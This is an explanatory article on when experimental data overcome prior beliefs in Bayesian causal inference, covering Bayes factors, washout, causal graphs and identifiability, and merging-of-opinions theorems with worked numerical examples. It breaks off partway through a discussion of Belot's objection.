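# When experimental data outweigh the prior in Bayesian causal inference

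## Priors, evidence and causal hypotheses: the basic ideas

In Bayesian causal inference, an investigator assigns probabilities to rival causal hypotheses and revises them as data come in. The hypotheses might be that a drug speeds recovery and that it has no effect, or that X causes Y and that Y causes X. The probability of a hypothesis before the data arrive is its prior, and its revised probability is its posterior. Two investigators with different priors can reach different posteriors from the same data. Many Bayesians accept this because they expect the disagreement to shrink as evidence accumulates.

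Observational data record what happened when nobody set the value of any variable. Experimental data come from studies in which the experimenter sets one or more variables, as in a randomised trial. Some causal disagreements persist however much observational data are collected, but experimental data can resolve them quickly.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

The odds of one hypothesis against another are the ratio of their probabilities. A hypothesis with probability 0.9 against a single rival has odds of 9 to 1. In these terms Bayes' rule is a multiplication:

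posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

The Bayes factor is the probability of the data under the first hypothesis divided by their probability under the second. As Kass and Raftery (1995), in *Bayes Factors*, pointed out, the data multiply the odds by this same number whatever the prior odds were, so the Bayes factor can serve as a measure of the evidence taken alone. (They trace the term to the statistician I. J. Good, who credited the method to Alan Turing and, independently, to Harold Jeffreys.)

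The posterior still depends on the prior. Titelbaum (2022), in *The Problem of the Priors and Alternatives to Bayesianism*, gives the example of a medical test whose positive result multiplies the odds of disease by 9. After a positive result, a doctor who initially thought disease and health equally likely is 90% confident that the patient is ill, while one who initially put the probability of disease at one in a thousand is still below 1%.

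### The two priors in a causal hypothesis

Suppose that half of all patients with some illness recover without treatment, and that 72 out of 100 recover after random assignment to a drug. One hypothesis is that the drug does nothing, leaving each patient's chance of recovery at 1/2. Another is that the drug raises the chance to exactly 3/4. The arithmetic is the same as in a coin-tossing example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* (2004), and gives a Bayes factor of about 17,800 in favour of 3/4. Someone who initially thought the first hypothesis 100 times as plausible as the second would end up with odds of about 178 to 1 in favour of the second.

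Real causal hypotheses are seldom so exact. "The drug changes the recovery rate" does not specify a rate, so it gives the data no definite probability. To get one, the investigator has to assign probabilities to the possible rates and average the probability of the data over them. The distribution over the unknown quantities within a hypothesis is the parameter prior, and the averaged probability of the data is the marginal likelihood. The hypothesis prior is a separate quantity, the prior probability of the hypothesis as a whole. When hypotheses have unknown parameters, the Bayes factor is the ratio of their marginal likelihoods.

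In the drug example, a uniform parameter prior treats every recovery rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, so every count of recoveries from 0 to 100 has the same marginal likelihood, 1/101, or about 0.0099. If the drug does nothing, the probability of exactly 72 recoveries is about 0.0000039, so the Bayes factor is about 2,500. If the investigator is sure that the drug does no harm and spreads the parameter prior evenly over only the rates above 1/2, the Bayes factor doubles to about 5,000. The difference comes from the parameter prior, because both calculations use the same data and neither uses the hypothesis prior. An investigator who gives "effect" and "no effect" a probability of one half each must therefore still choose a parameter prior, and even a vague one affects the Bayes factor.

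Research on learning causal structure from data keeps the same division. The hypotheses are usually causal graphs, diagrams without cycles whose arrows run from direct causes to their effects. The method in *Being Bayesian about Network Structure* (2013) starts with a distribution over graphs and then adds a distribution over each graph's parameters. According to the paper, researchers usually consider the prior over structures the less important component, and most make it uniform. Lungu, Dhir and colleagues (2026) also use a uniform prior over structures in *The relative value of interventional and observational samples*, giving probability 1/3 to each of three graphs on two variables (X→Y, Y→X and no arrow). They leave the parameter prior open so that they can study its effect.

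### What washout means

If two investigators start with different priors for a hypothesis and reach posteriors p₁ and p₂ after n observations, washout occurs when |p₁ − p₂| tends to zero as n grows.

Suppose two people agree on the Bayes factor for a hypothesis but give it prior probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. Their prior odds are 1/9 and 9, which differ by a factor of 81.

| Bayes factor | Posterior from 0.1 | Posterior from 0.9 | Gap in probability | Gap in log-odds |
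|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.900 | 0.80 | 4.39 |
| 10 | 0.526 | 0.989 | 0.46 | 4.39 |
| 100 | 0.917 | 0.999 | 0.08 | 4.39 |
| 1,000 | 0.991 | 0.9999 | 0.009 | 4.39 |

The last column never changes because Bayes' rule is addition on the log-odds scale. Each person adds the same log Bayes factor to a different starting point, so the distance between them stays at ln 81, or about 4.39. The gap in probability shrinks when the Bayes factor B is large, because both probabilities approach 1 and cannot pass it. Each person's remaining doubt (one minus the posterior probability) is then roughly 1/(B × prior odds), and the gap in this example is close to 8.9/B.

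In the blog post *Priors don't wash out*, the philosopher Pruss (2012) treats the constant column as the one that matters. When the person who started at 0.1 has reached 0.99, the other is at about 0.99988, and the first still considers the hypothesis roughly 81 times as likely to be false as the second does. Pruss argues that these two probabilities look close only because probability is the wrong scale. A commenter replied that subtracting one probability from the other is the most straightforward measure of difference, and that this difference does go to zero.

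Both are right about the arithmetic, and which scale to use depends on the decision being made. A gap of 0.009 is too small to matter for most practical choices. But it can matter a great deal if the hypothesis is "this drug is not lethal", because the expected number of deaths is proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is false, and the two people's estimates of that probability still differ by a factor of about 80. The usual definition, also used here, is based on the gap in probability. Pruss's title is too strong on that definition, but Pruss's second point still holds. The gap closes only as the posteriors approach 0 or 1, and a good deal of evidence may come in before they are close to either.

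Evidence can also widen the gap between two people's probabilities before narrowing it. This can happen when both start out sceptical, because evidence for the hypothesis convinces the less sceptical person first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on inductive logic describes an HIV test that is positive for 99% of infected people and 5% of uninfected people, so the Bayes factor for a positive result is 19.8. A positive result raises a prior of 0.10 to a posterior of 0.69, and a prior of 0.001 to 0.02. Two doctors who held these priors because they disagreed about the patient's risk group would start about 0.10 apart and be 0.67 apart after the first positive result. If errors on repeat tests are independent, a second positive result would bring their probabilities to 0.98 and 0.28, and a third would bring them to 0.999 and 0.89.

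All this assumes that people share a Bayes factor, which they do not if their parameter priors differ. The gap between their posterior log-odds on the hypotheses is then the gap between their prior log-odds plus the logarithm of the ratio of their Bayes factors. In the drug example, the two parameter priors give Bayes factors of 2,500 and 5,000, which shifts the gap of 4.39 by only ln 2, or about 0.7. The probabilities still converge if both Bayes factors become extreme in the same direction. Convergence theorems give conditions under which this happens, but causal hypotheses do not always meet them.

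### Causal graphs, confounding and intervention

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* gives the example of Cheryl, who has a potassium deficiency on 20% of days. The deficiency makes her likely to eat a banana and, separately, likely to get a migraine. Each has probability 0.9 on deficient days and 0.1 on other days. The causal graph has one arrow from deficiency to bananas and another from deficiency to migraines, but none between bananas and migraines.

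A diary of Cheryl's days would show migraines on about 65% of days with a banana and 12% of days without. The association comes entirely from the common cause, which statisticians call confounding. If someone made Cheryl eat a banana or stopped her from eating one, the chance of a migraine would be 26% either way.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl's do-operator marks the difference. P(migraine | banana) is the 0.65 in the diary, whereas P(migraine | do(banana)) is the 0.26 that follows from an intervention. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, define the operation on a set of equations, one for each variable. The operation do(x) replaces the equation that normally determines X with X = x and leaves the other equations unchanged. On the graph, this removes every arrow into X. A randomised trial does the same thing physically, since Cheryl's potassium level can't influence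 whether she eats a banana if a coin toss determines it.

Observational data can sometimes give the same answer. If the diary also records the deficiency, we can calculate the migraine rate on banana days with and without it, then weight each rate by how common that kind of day is overall, which gives 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. The misleading 0.65 comes from weighting by how common deficiency is on banana days, which is 69%. This correction is called backdoor adjustment, and it works for any set of recorded variables that includes no effects of X and blocks every path between X and Y that has an arrow pointing into X.

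Such a correction is impossible without a record of the deficiency. A diary that records only bananas and migraines is as consistent with bananas causing migraines as it is with the true explanation, however many years it covers. The effect is then not identifiable. Pearl and Bareinboim define a causal quantity as identifiable, given some assumptions, if any two models that satisfy the assumptions and produce the same distribution of data also give the same value for that quantity. Informally, unlimited data of the given kind would determine it.

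### Graphs that observation cannot separate

The direction of an arrow can be unidentifiable from observations alone, even when no variables are hidden. Suppose X is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and Y is X plus independent normal noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The joint distribution is exactly the same if Y is drawn first, from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2, and X is half of Y plus independent normal noise with mean 0 and variance 1/2. Lungu and colleagues prove this in general for two variables with a linear relation and normal noise of unknown variance. For any parameters under X→Y, there are parameters under Y→X that give every possible observation the same probability. Setting X to 3 in an experiment would reveal the direction, because the average of Y would become 3 if X causes Y and stay at 0 if Y causes X.

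Graphs are Markov equivalent when they imply the same conditional independences among the observed variables. X→Y and Y→X are equivalent because neither implies any. With three variables, the chain X→Y→Z, the reversed chain X←Y←Z and the fork X←Y→Z are all equivalent, since X and Z are associated but become independent once Y is known. The graph X→Y←Z, where two causes share an effect, belongs to a different class. For example, suppose a gas grill has a flame exactly when both the gas and the igniter are on, and the two settings are independent. When there is no flame, the settings become dependent, because if the gas was on, the igniter must have been off. Observational data with a pattern like this can be enough to determine the direction of some arrows.

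Equivalent graphs can imply very different effect sizes. Cintron and Thoemmes (2026), in *Revisiting Equivalent Structural Models Through the Mediation Models’ Markov Equivalence Class*, take three variables with correlations of 0.10 between X and M, 0.74 between X and Y, and 0.47 between M and Y. In their true model, M affects Y, and X has an indirect effect of 0.04 on Y through M. Reversing the arrow from M to Y gives a model in which X has an indirect effect of 0.65 on M through Y. Both models fit the correlations perfectly. Cintron and Thoemmes warn against a habit among psychologists of reversing an arrow and preferring whichever model shows the larger or more significant indirect effect, because the size of the coefficients does not indicate which model is true.

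*A Bayesian Approach to Learning Causal Networks* (2013) treats X→Y and Y→X as separate causal hypotheses. They imply different effects of changing X, so each needs its own hypothesis prior, even though observational data may never favour one over the other. If the graphs only summarised independences, they would be equivalent and count as one hypothesis, so separate priors would make no sense.

Inferring a graph from independences also requires an assumption called faithfulness, which is that every independence in the distribution comes from the graph rather than from effects that happen to cancel exactly. Suppose that exercise burns 300 calories a day and also makes people hungry enough to eat 300 more. Exercise and weight would then be independent, although exercise affects weight both directly and through food intake. A trial that randomised exercise alone would find no effect on weight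 either. To detect the direct effect, the experimenter would have to hold food intake fixed as well.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causal models cites a theorem that, in linear models, the parameter values producing exact cancellation have measure zero. Any parameter prior with an ordinary density therefore gives them zero probability. Near-cancellation, however, has positive probability under most such priors, and in a sample of realistic size it can look just like independence.

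### Ways in which a prior can be bad

The mildest fault a prior can have is giving a true hypothesis a low probability. Raising that probability to 0.95 takes a Bayes factor of 171 from a prior of 0.1, about 19,000 from 0.001, and about 19 million from one in a million. The drug trial's Bayes factor of 2,500 would raise a prior of 0.001 only to about 0.7. A low prior delays the right conclusion, sometimes for longer than is practical, but a large enough Bayes factor will always overcome it.

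No Bayes factor can rescue a hypothesis whose prior is zero, because zero odds multiplied by any finite number are still zero. Few people would declare a serious causal hypothesis impossible. They do the same thing without noticing when they leave it off the list. Imagine an investigator of Cheryl's migraines who considers only that bananas cause migraines, that migraines cause banana-eating, and that the two are unrelated. The diary soon rules out "unrelated". A randomised experiment on bananas then finds a migraine rate of 0.26 with or without them, which rules out the first hypothesis. The posterior settles with near certainty on migraines causing banana-eating, which is false, and more data of the same two kinds will only strengthen it. The potassium deficiency was never on the list. (An experiment that changed the migraines themselves would expose the mistake.)

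Prior probabilities of zero can also keep people from agreeing. *Essays on Learning and Induction* states that differences in priors wash out provided that the two agents give probability zero to the same events. Titelbaum adds that neither agent may give probability zero to the true hypothesis.

The remaining fault lies in the model used to represent a hypothesis. Suppose that a trial gives low, medium and high doses of a drug to groups of equal size, and that patients do well on the medium dose and equally poorly on the other two. An investigator gives the hypothesis "the dose matters" a prior of 0.99 and represents it by a straight line relating outcome to dose. The rival hypothesis, "the dose does not matter", is a flat line. The straight line that best fits these data is also flat, so the sloping model's extra parameter does not improve the fit, and the Bayes factor penalizes the model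 for spreading its probability over slopes that the data do not show. As the number of patients grows, the Bayes factor tends to shift towards "the dose does not matter". The investigator was right that the dose matters and gave that hypothesis a high prior, but the model was misspecified, meaning that none of the distributions under either hypothesis was the one that produced the data.

One precaution is to reserve some probability for a catch-all hypothesis, "none of the above". However, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on inductive logic, the data have no objective probability under a catch-all. Two investigators who both include one can therefore still disagree about its Bayes factor until someone specifies the missing hypothesis.

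## The case that enough evidence overrides an open-minded prior

Subjective Bayesians require only that a prior obey the laws of probability, so two reasonable people may start from very different priors. Critics complain that this turns scientific conclusions into matters of opinion. The usual reply is that shared evidence brings Bayesians into agreement wherever they start. Zaffora Blando's *Bayesian Merging of Opinions and Algorithmic Randomness* traces the theorems behind this reply to the statistician L. J. Savage's 1954 work. In 1963, Savage, Ward Edwards and Harold Lindman wrote that this merging of opinions is "one reason why empirical research is called 'objective'". The philosopher Patrick Suppes held in 1966 that a well-designed experiment "will swamp divergent prior distributions".

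Edwards, Lindman and Savage required that the prior not be too small in the region the data favour, or too sharply peaked elsewhere. A prior that meets these conditions leads to nearly the same posterior as a uniform prior would. So enough evidence will overcome a bad prior if investigators rule out nothing that might be true and their experiments can distinguish between the hypotheses. The arithmetic also suggests that a bad prior does less harm than one might expect.

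### How fast the evidence grows

The simplest case has two hypotheses, each of which gives every outcome a definite probability. Let p be the true distribution and q its rival. If the observations are independent, the Bayes factor is a product of ratios p(x)/q(x), one for each observation, and its logarithm is a sum:

log Bayes factor = log[p(x₁)/q(x₁)] + … + log[p(xₙ)/q(xₙ)]

By the law of large numbers, the average of these terms approaches its expected value under the true distribution, which is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

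D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log[p(x)/q(x)]

After n observations the log Bayes factor is therefore close to nD, and the Bayes factor grows roughly like e^(nD). D is never negative, because the logarithm of any ratio r is at most r − 1, so the expected value of log[q(x)/p(x)] is at most Σ q(x) − 1, which is zero. D equals zero only when p and q give every outcome the same probability. The odds of a false hypothesis against the true one thus fall roughly exponentially with n, provided that their predictions differ at all.

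Suppose that half of all patients recover without treatment and that a drug raises the rate to 0.6. We compare the true hypothesis, that the recovery rate under the drug is 0.6, with the hypothesis that it is 0.5. Each recovery adds ln(0.6/0.5) = 0.182 to the log Bayes factor for the true hypothesis, and each failure subtracts 0.223. The average gain is 0.6 × 0.182 − 0.4 × 0.223, or about 0.020 nats per patient (a nat is the unit of a natural logarithm). An investigator who starts with odds of 999 to 1 against the true hypothesis needs a log Bayes factor of ln 999, about 6.9, to reach even odds, which takes about 343 patients on average.

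| True rate, against a rival of 0.5 | Nats per patient | Patients to reach even odds from 1 to 999 | Patients to reach even odds from 1 to 999,999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.131 | 53 | 106 |
| 0.60 | 0.0201 | 343 | 686 |
| 0.51 | 0.00020 | about 34,500 | about 69,100 |

The number of patients needed depends on the prior only through its logarithm, so someone a thousand times more sceptical needs only twice as many patients in this example. The size of the effect matters far more. When the rival rate is one half, D is close to twice the square of the difference between the rates, so a drug with a tenth of the effect needs a trial about a hundred times as large.

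These figures are averages, and individual trials vary widely around them. After 343 patients, the log Bayes factor has a standard deviation of about 3.7, so the odds would still be against the true hypothesis in roughly half of such trials. The investigator would need about 800 patients for a 95% chance of passing even odds.

### Agreement on likelihoods without agreement on priors

James Hawthorne gives a general theorem of this kind in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on inductive logic. It covers a sequence of experiments that may all differ in kind, as long as their outcomes are independent under each hypothesis.

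Its first part covers experiments that could refute the rival outright. If each of m experiments has a probability of at least δ of producing an outcome that the rival makes impossible, then the chance of refuting the rival is at least 1 − (1 − δ)^m. With 19 experiments and δ = 0.1, this lower bound is about 0.865. In Hawthorne's example, a single detected proton decay refutes a theory on which protons never decay, even if the true theory makes decays so rare that physicists must watch trillions of protons to detect one.

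Most causal hypotheses make outcomes more or less likely without forbidding any, and the second part of the theorem is for them. Let D̄ be the average Kullback-Leibler divergence per experiment, this time in bits (logarithms to base 2). Suppose that the rival gives every possible outcome at least γ times the probability that the true hypothesis gives it, where γ is some positive number below about 0.135. Then the probability that the likelihood ratio of rival to truth falls below a chosen small number ε is greater than

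1 − (log₂ γ)² / [n(D̄ + (log₂ ε)/n)²]

once n is large enough for nD̄ to exceed −log₂ ε. The shortfall from certainty shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. Hawthorne describes this as an overly cautious bound, and the drug example bears that out. To promise a 95% chance of overcoming odds of 1 to 999, the formula requires nearly 200,000 patients, against the 800 or so from the direct calculation.

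The theorem contains no prior, so its conclusion holds for people with different priors, and even for people who revise their priors partway through. The only condition is that they do not lower the probability of the true hypothesis towards zero faster than the evidence raises it.

Hawthorne's theorem holds only if there is agreement on the likelihoods and D̄ stays above zero. When X→Y and Y→X give every possible observation the same probability, D̄ is zero for observational data, but an experiment that sets X can make it positive. Agreement on likelihoods is harder to reach for a hypothesis such as "the drug changes the recovery rate", because its likelihood depends on the parameter prior. The theorem applies to comparisons between "no effect" and any exact rate, but it is not enough by itself to compare "no effect" with "some effect".

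### Learning an unknown quantity

Joseph Doob proved in 1949 that a Bayesian can expect to learn the value of an unknown quantity. Suppose the data are independent draws from a distribution with an unknown parameter θ, and different values of θ give different distributions. Then, under mild technical conditions on the spaces involved, the posterior concentrates around the true value of θ with probability 1 as the data accumulate, except possibly when the true value lies in a set to which the prior gives probability zero.

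The proof uses the fact that, in Bayesian updating, an investigator's current probability for a claim equals the average of the probabilities they might hold after the next observation. A sequence with this property is called a martingale, and Doob had shown that a martingale confined between 0 and 1 must converge to a limit. If an infinite record of data would determine whether the claim is true, that limit is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. Stewart and Nielsen state the result in this form in *Another Approach to Consensus and Maximally Informed Opinions with Increasing Evidence*.

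For a single recovery rate, under any prior with positive density everywhere between 0 and 1, the posterior concentrates around the true rate as data accumulate, wherever in that range it lies. In this case, that largely answers an objection to Doob's theorem. The theorem guarantees convergence except on a set of parameter values that has probability zero under the investigator's own prior, and critics object that this uses the prior to justify itself.

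In 1982, Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir proved a convergence theorem that comes closer to covering scientific theories than results about coin tosses and recovery counts do. It applies to sentences in a formal language rich enough to include arithmetic. Its main condition is that the evidence statements separate the possible worlds, which means that any two worlds differ on at least one such statement. Then, with probability 1, the posterior of every sentence tends to 1 if the sentence is true and to 0 if it is false. If two people also give probability zero to exactly the same sentences, the largest gap between their posteriors tends to zero.

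Causal hypotheses can easily violate the separation condition. For example, Cheryl's diary of bananas and migraines does not separate a world in which bananas cause migraines from one in which a potassium deficiency causes both. Statements about what happens when someone forces the choice of food would separate these two worlds.

### The Blackwell–Dubins theorem

Doob's theorem compares one person's beliefs with the truth. In 1962 the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the best-known theorem comparing two people's beliefs with each other. Let P and Q be the two people's probability distributions over infinite data sequences, after averaging over their priors. After n observations, let dₙ be the largest difference between their updated probabilities for any one event, including events that depend on the entire infinite future. If Q is absolutely continuous with respect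 to P, then dₙ tends to zero with probability 1 according to Q.

Absolute continuity means that any event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q, so the person with P has ruled out nothing that the person with Q considers possible. If the condition holds in both directions, the two people agree on which events are possible, as Miller and Sanchirico (1996) put it in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*. Each can then be certain that their opinions will merge. They may still disagree to any extent about how probable the possible events are.

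QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* gives a full proof. The proof starts by defining Zₙ as the probability of the first n observations under Q divided by their probability under P.

1. From P's point of view, Zₙ is a fair game. An outcome x multiplies it by Q(x)/P(x), where both probabilities take account of the data so far, and the average of that factor under P is Σ P(x) × Q(x)/P(x) = 1. Like Doob's posteriors, Zₙ is a martingale.
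2. A fair game that can't go below zero settles at a finite limit, Z∞. Absolute continuity ensures that this limit converts P's probabilities for whole sequences into Q's. It also follows that Z∞ is positive with probability 1 according to Q.
3. The remaining disagreement is dₙ = E[|Z∞ − Zₙ|]/(2Zₙ), where E is P's expectation after n observations. The numerator tends to zero and the denominator tends to a positive number, so dₙ tends to zero.

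The idea behind the algebra is that Zₙ is a running Bayes factor between the two people. Once it has stopped changing, no future data could noticeably favour one of them over the other, which is possible only if they expect the same future data.

QuantEcon illustrates the theorem with a sceptic who initially expects a coin to land heads one time in nine and an optimist who expects eight in nine. Both priors cover every rate between 0 and 1. After n tosses, their forecasts for the next toss differ by 7/(n + 9), which is 0.064 after 100 tosses and 0.011 after 600. The largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event shrinks more slowly. In a simulation with a true rate of 0.65, it fell from 0.99 at the start to 0.23 after 600 tosses. The two posteriors narrow as they move closer together, so even when their centres are close, a substantial part of each lies outside the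 other.

The speed also depends on the true rate. In 80 simulated runs with rates drawn from the sceptic's prior, the largest disagreement averaged 0.49 after 500 tosses and 0.30 after 2,000. The slowest runs had true rates below 0.004, where the optimist's prior has almost no density, though enough to satisfy absolute continuity.

Stewart and Nielsen describe a later extension of the theorem to groups, by Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld (1990). If a finite group of people have priors that agree on what is possible, their opinions merge, as do those of anyone whose prior is a weighted average of theirs. The merging is uniform, meaning that for any desired level of agreement, one sample size is enough for all of them. Stewart and Nielsen then prove a version for people who learn from uncertain evidence, such as a glimpse in poor light, which raises the probability of an observation without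 making it certain.

The theorem assumes that probabilities add up over infinitely many mutually exclusive events, which Savage's own axioms for rational preference do not require. Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014), in *Merging and Testing Opinions*, give an example in which people satisfy Savage's axioms, start from compatible opinions and still disagree for ever. A subjective Bayesian who wants the theorem's guarantee therefore has to accept this addition rule as well as Savage's axioms.

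### What absolute continuity excludes

Ann is certain that a coin is fair. Ben has a uniform prior over its chance of landing heads. Suppose the coin is fair and 10,000 tosses produce 5,000 heads. Ben's forecast for the next toss is (5,000 + 1)/(10,000 + 2), exactly one half, the same as Ann's. Ben is also about 95% confident that the chance of heads lies within 0.01 of one half.

If someone now asks them whether the long-run frequency of heads is exactly one half, Ann's probability is 1 and Ben's is 0. These were their probabilities before the first toss, and no later toss will change them. A uniform distribution spreads its probability over a continuum and leaves none for any single point. The quantity dₙ in the Blackwell–Dubins theorem therefore stays at 1 for ever, although the forecasts for the next toss converge. (With a biased coin even those forecasts would stay apart, because Ann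 would go on saying one half.)

Ann and Ben agree that every finite run of heads and tails is possible, so neither will ever see anything they had ruled out. They disagree only about a property of the infinite sequence. Zaffora Blando explains that agreement about which finite data are possible does not imply absolute continuity, and Ehud Lehrer and Ehud Kalai proved in 1994 that merging in the Blackwell–Dubins sense requires absolute continuity.

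A third person, Carla, gives a probability of one half to the coin being exactly fair and spreads the other half uniformly. The 5,000 heads in 10,000 tosses have a probability of about 0.008 if the coin is fair and 1/10,001 under the uniform prior. The Bayes factor for fairness is therefore about 80, so Carla's probability that the coin is fair rises from 0.5 to 0.988. Her prior excludes nothing that Ann or Ben considers possible, so each of them can be certain that Carla's probabilities will merge with their own, although Ann's and Ben's can't merge with each other.

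"No causal effect" is the same kind of hypothesis as "exactly fair", because in a randomised trial it means that the difference between the treated and untreated recovery rates is exactly zero. An investigator like Ben, with a smooth prior over all possible differences, gives this hypothesis probability zero. Such an investigator can learn that the effect is smaller than any chosen threshold but can never come to believe that it is absent, whereas an investigator like Carla can.

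Whether this matters depends on what the trial is for. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe the drug needs an estimate of its effect, and Ben's would be about as good as Carla's. But if the question is whether the drug has any effect on recovery, Ben assumed before the trial that it does. Some investigators would defend that assumption because they think every treatment has some effect, however slight. Researchers who compare causal graphs usually, like Carla, give the graph without an arrow its own positive prior probability.

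The same distinction applies to how closely one person's beliefs can approach the truth. QuantEcon shows that, for independent draws with an unknown parameter, forecasts of the entire future merge with the true probabilities only if the prior gives positive probability to the parameter's exact true value. With a smooth prior, the forecast for the next observation still converges to the true probability.

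### Convergence or discredit

Absolute continuity is fragile. Vovk (2023), in *Convergence of opinions*, describes two forecasters who disagree only about two events. The first forecaster gives one event a probability of one in a million and the second gives it zero, and the roles are reversed for the other event. The symmetric form of the Blackwell–Dubins theorem does not apply to them, although hardly anyone would call their views incompatible.

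Vovk replaces the assumption with a betting game. Before each outcome, both forecasters announce probabilities for the whole future and must trade at the corresponding prices. A sceptic starts with one unit of money against each forecaster and can buy contracts from either. Vovk proves that the sceptic has a strategy which ensures that the two forecasts converge, in the same strong sense as in the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, or that the sceptic's money grows without limit against at least one of the forecasters. A forecaster who loses an unlimited amount at prices they chose themselves is discredited. The theorem does not assume that the outcomes follow any probability distribution.

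The strategy exploits the forecasters' disagreement. Suppose one forecaster always gives heads a probability of 0.6 and the other always gives it 0.5. The overlap between them is defined as H = √(0.6 × 0.5) + √(0.4 × 0.5), which is about 0.995. On every toss, the sceptic stakes all the money set aside for betting against the first forecaster on a contract that multiplies it by √(0.5/0.6)/H if the coin lands heads and by √(0.5/0.4)/H if it lands tails. This contract is fair at the first forecaster's prices. The sceptic makes the same bet against the second forecaster, but with the ratios inside the square roots inverted.

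The product of the two multipliers is 1/H² whichever way the coin lands, because the square roots cancel. The geometric mean of the sceptic's two accounts therefore grows by a factor of 1/H, or about 0.5%, on every toss. After 1,000 tosses it is about 160, so at least one account must hold 160 units or more. In Vovk's full strategy, the sceptic uses contracts that run over several steps and bets only when the overlap has fallen below a chosen level. If the overlap falls below that level infinitely often, the sceptic's winnings have no limit. If not, the forecasts have converged.

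Ann's and Ben's forecasts of the infinite future never converge, so the theorem implies that one of them must lose. A bettor who trades against Ann soon becomes rich if the coin is biased, and Ben loses if it is fair. After 5,000 heads in 10,000 tosses, someone who bet according to Ann's probabilities at Ben's prices would have multiplied the stake by 80, the same as the Bayes factor that convinced Carla. After an even split in a million tosses, the multiple would be about 800. An investigator who gives "no effect" a probability of zero is in Ben's position when a drug really does nothing. The investigator's forecasts for individual patients become almost perfect, but the losses still grow, slowly and without limit.

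Vovk regards the theorem's lack of any rate as a big disadvantage, which the 1962 original shares. More precise versions exist, but they cover only one-step-ahead forecasts.

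## The case that long-run guarantees say too little

The convergence theorems describe a limit that no investigator reaches. The philosopher of science John Earman made this point in *Bayes or Bust?* (1992), where he also objected to the phrase "almost surely", which appears in nearly all of the theorems. Later critics went further, some arguing that the theorems are an embarrassment for the Bayesians who rely on them, and others that the theorems' conditions are rarely met.

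### No date for agreement

The Blackwell–Dubins theorem guarantees that two people who agree on what is possible will come to agree closely, but it gives no sample size, and no single sample size would be enough for every such pair. Suppose a sceptic and an optimist both start with a uniform prior on a drug's unknown recovery rate. The sceptic then adds k imaginary patients who all failed to recover, and the optimist adds k who all recovered. Both resulting priors have positive density at every rate between 0 and 1, so the two agree on what is possible. After n real patients, their forecasts for the next one differ by k/(n + k + 2), whatever the results were. The sceptic and optimist in QuantEcon's simulation correspond to k = 7.

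| Imaginary patients (k) | Gap after 100 real patients | After 10,000 | After 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.064 | 0.0007 | 0.000007 |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.001 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

Every row tends to zero, so for each pair of people there is a sample size that brings them close together, but no single sample size works for every pair. Whatever n is, a pair with k = 100n will still differ by more than 0.97 after n patients. The theorem guarantees only that each pair has some sufficient n. The claim that a trial of a certain size will settle the matter is much stronger, because it requires one n that works for every pair.

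The best reply is to limit whose priors count. If nobody's prior is worth more than 1,000 imaginary patients, data from 19,000 real ones bring any two such people's estimates within 0.05 of each other. Someone whose prior is worth a million patients claims to know as much as a trial of that size would reveal, and others can fairly ask how they know it. This reply seems right, but the laws of probability do not set the limit, so a subjective Bayesian needs another basis for it.

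People may move further apart before they agree, like the two doctors with the HIV test. Stewart and Nielsen (2022), in *Distention for Sets of Probabilities*, give a case in which this happens however an experiment turns out. One person assigns probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.6 to four possibilities, and another assigns 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6. Their probabilities for any event differ by at most 0.10. The experiment then tells them whether the truth is among the first two possibilities or the last two. The largest difference rises to 0.17 if it is among the first two, and to 0.11 if it is among the last two.

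Two people can even update in opposite directions on the same result. A simple theorem in Nielsen and Stewart's *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* states that evidence lowers the lower of two probabilities for a hypothesis and raises the higher one exactly when the Bayes factor is below 1 for the person with the lower probability and above 1 for the other. This can happen to people with different parameter priors, but not to people who share likelihoods. Suppose 60 of 100 patients recover on a drug, and the recovery rate without it is known to be one half. The Bayes factor for the hypothesis that the drug changes the rate is about 0.9 under a uniform parameter prior over all rates, and about 4.4 under a uniform prior over rates between 0.5 and 0.7. Two people who both gave the hypothesis a probability of 0.5 would now be at 0.48 and 0.81.

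### The meaning of "almost surely"

Doob's theorem guarantees convergence to the truth only "with probability 1", and that probability comes from the prior under examination. Earman called this qualification "a rug under which some unpleasant facts are swept". The philosopher Clark Glymour had made the same complaint in 1980, arguing that the theorem shows only that Bayesians are certain they will find the truth, not that they will.

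Ann is certain that a coin is fair. Her prior still satisfies the theorem, because it gives probability zero to every case in which she would fail.

The reply is to stop using the prior as the judge. Statisticians call a prior consistent at a hypothesis if, when that hypothesis is true, the posterior concentrates around it with probability 1 according to the hypothesis itself. David Freedman proved in 1963 that when an observation has finitely many possible outcomes, a prior is consistent at a hypothesis exactly when it gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of that hypothesis. Ann fails this test everywhere except at one half. Anyone whose prior covers all the biases passes it everywhere. For repeated trials with a finite set of outcomes, this answers Earman and Glymour. (A fair coin could still land heads a third of the time for ever, but the true hypothesis gives that a probability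 of zero.)

### Belot's charge of arrogance

In *Bayesian Orgulity*, Belot (2013) uses the Bayesian's certainty of success as an objection to Bayesianism. Suppose an investigator sees a sequence of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time, and wants to know whether it eventually settles into a repeating pattern. No finite number of digits can decide this. The investigator succeeds if their probability for a repeating pattern eventually stays at or above one half when there is one, and below one half when there is not.

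An open-minded investigator might give half of the prior to fair coin-tossing and spread the other half over a list of all the repeating sequences. The first sequence on the list gets nine tenths of that half, the second gets nine hundredths, and so on. Someone who chose the digits could keep this investigator wavering for ever:

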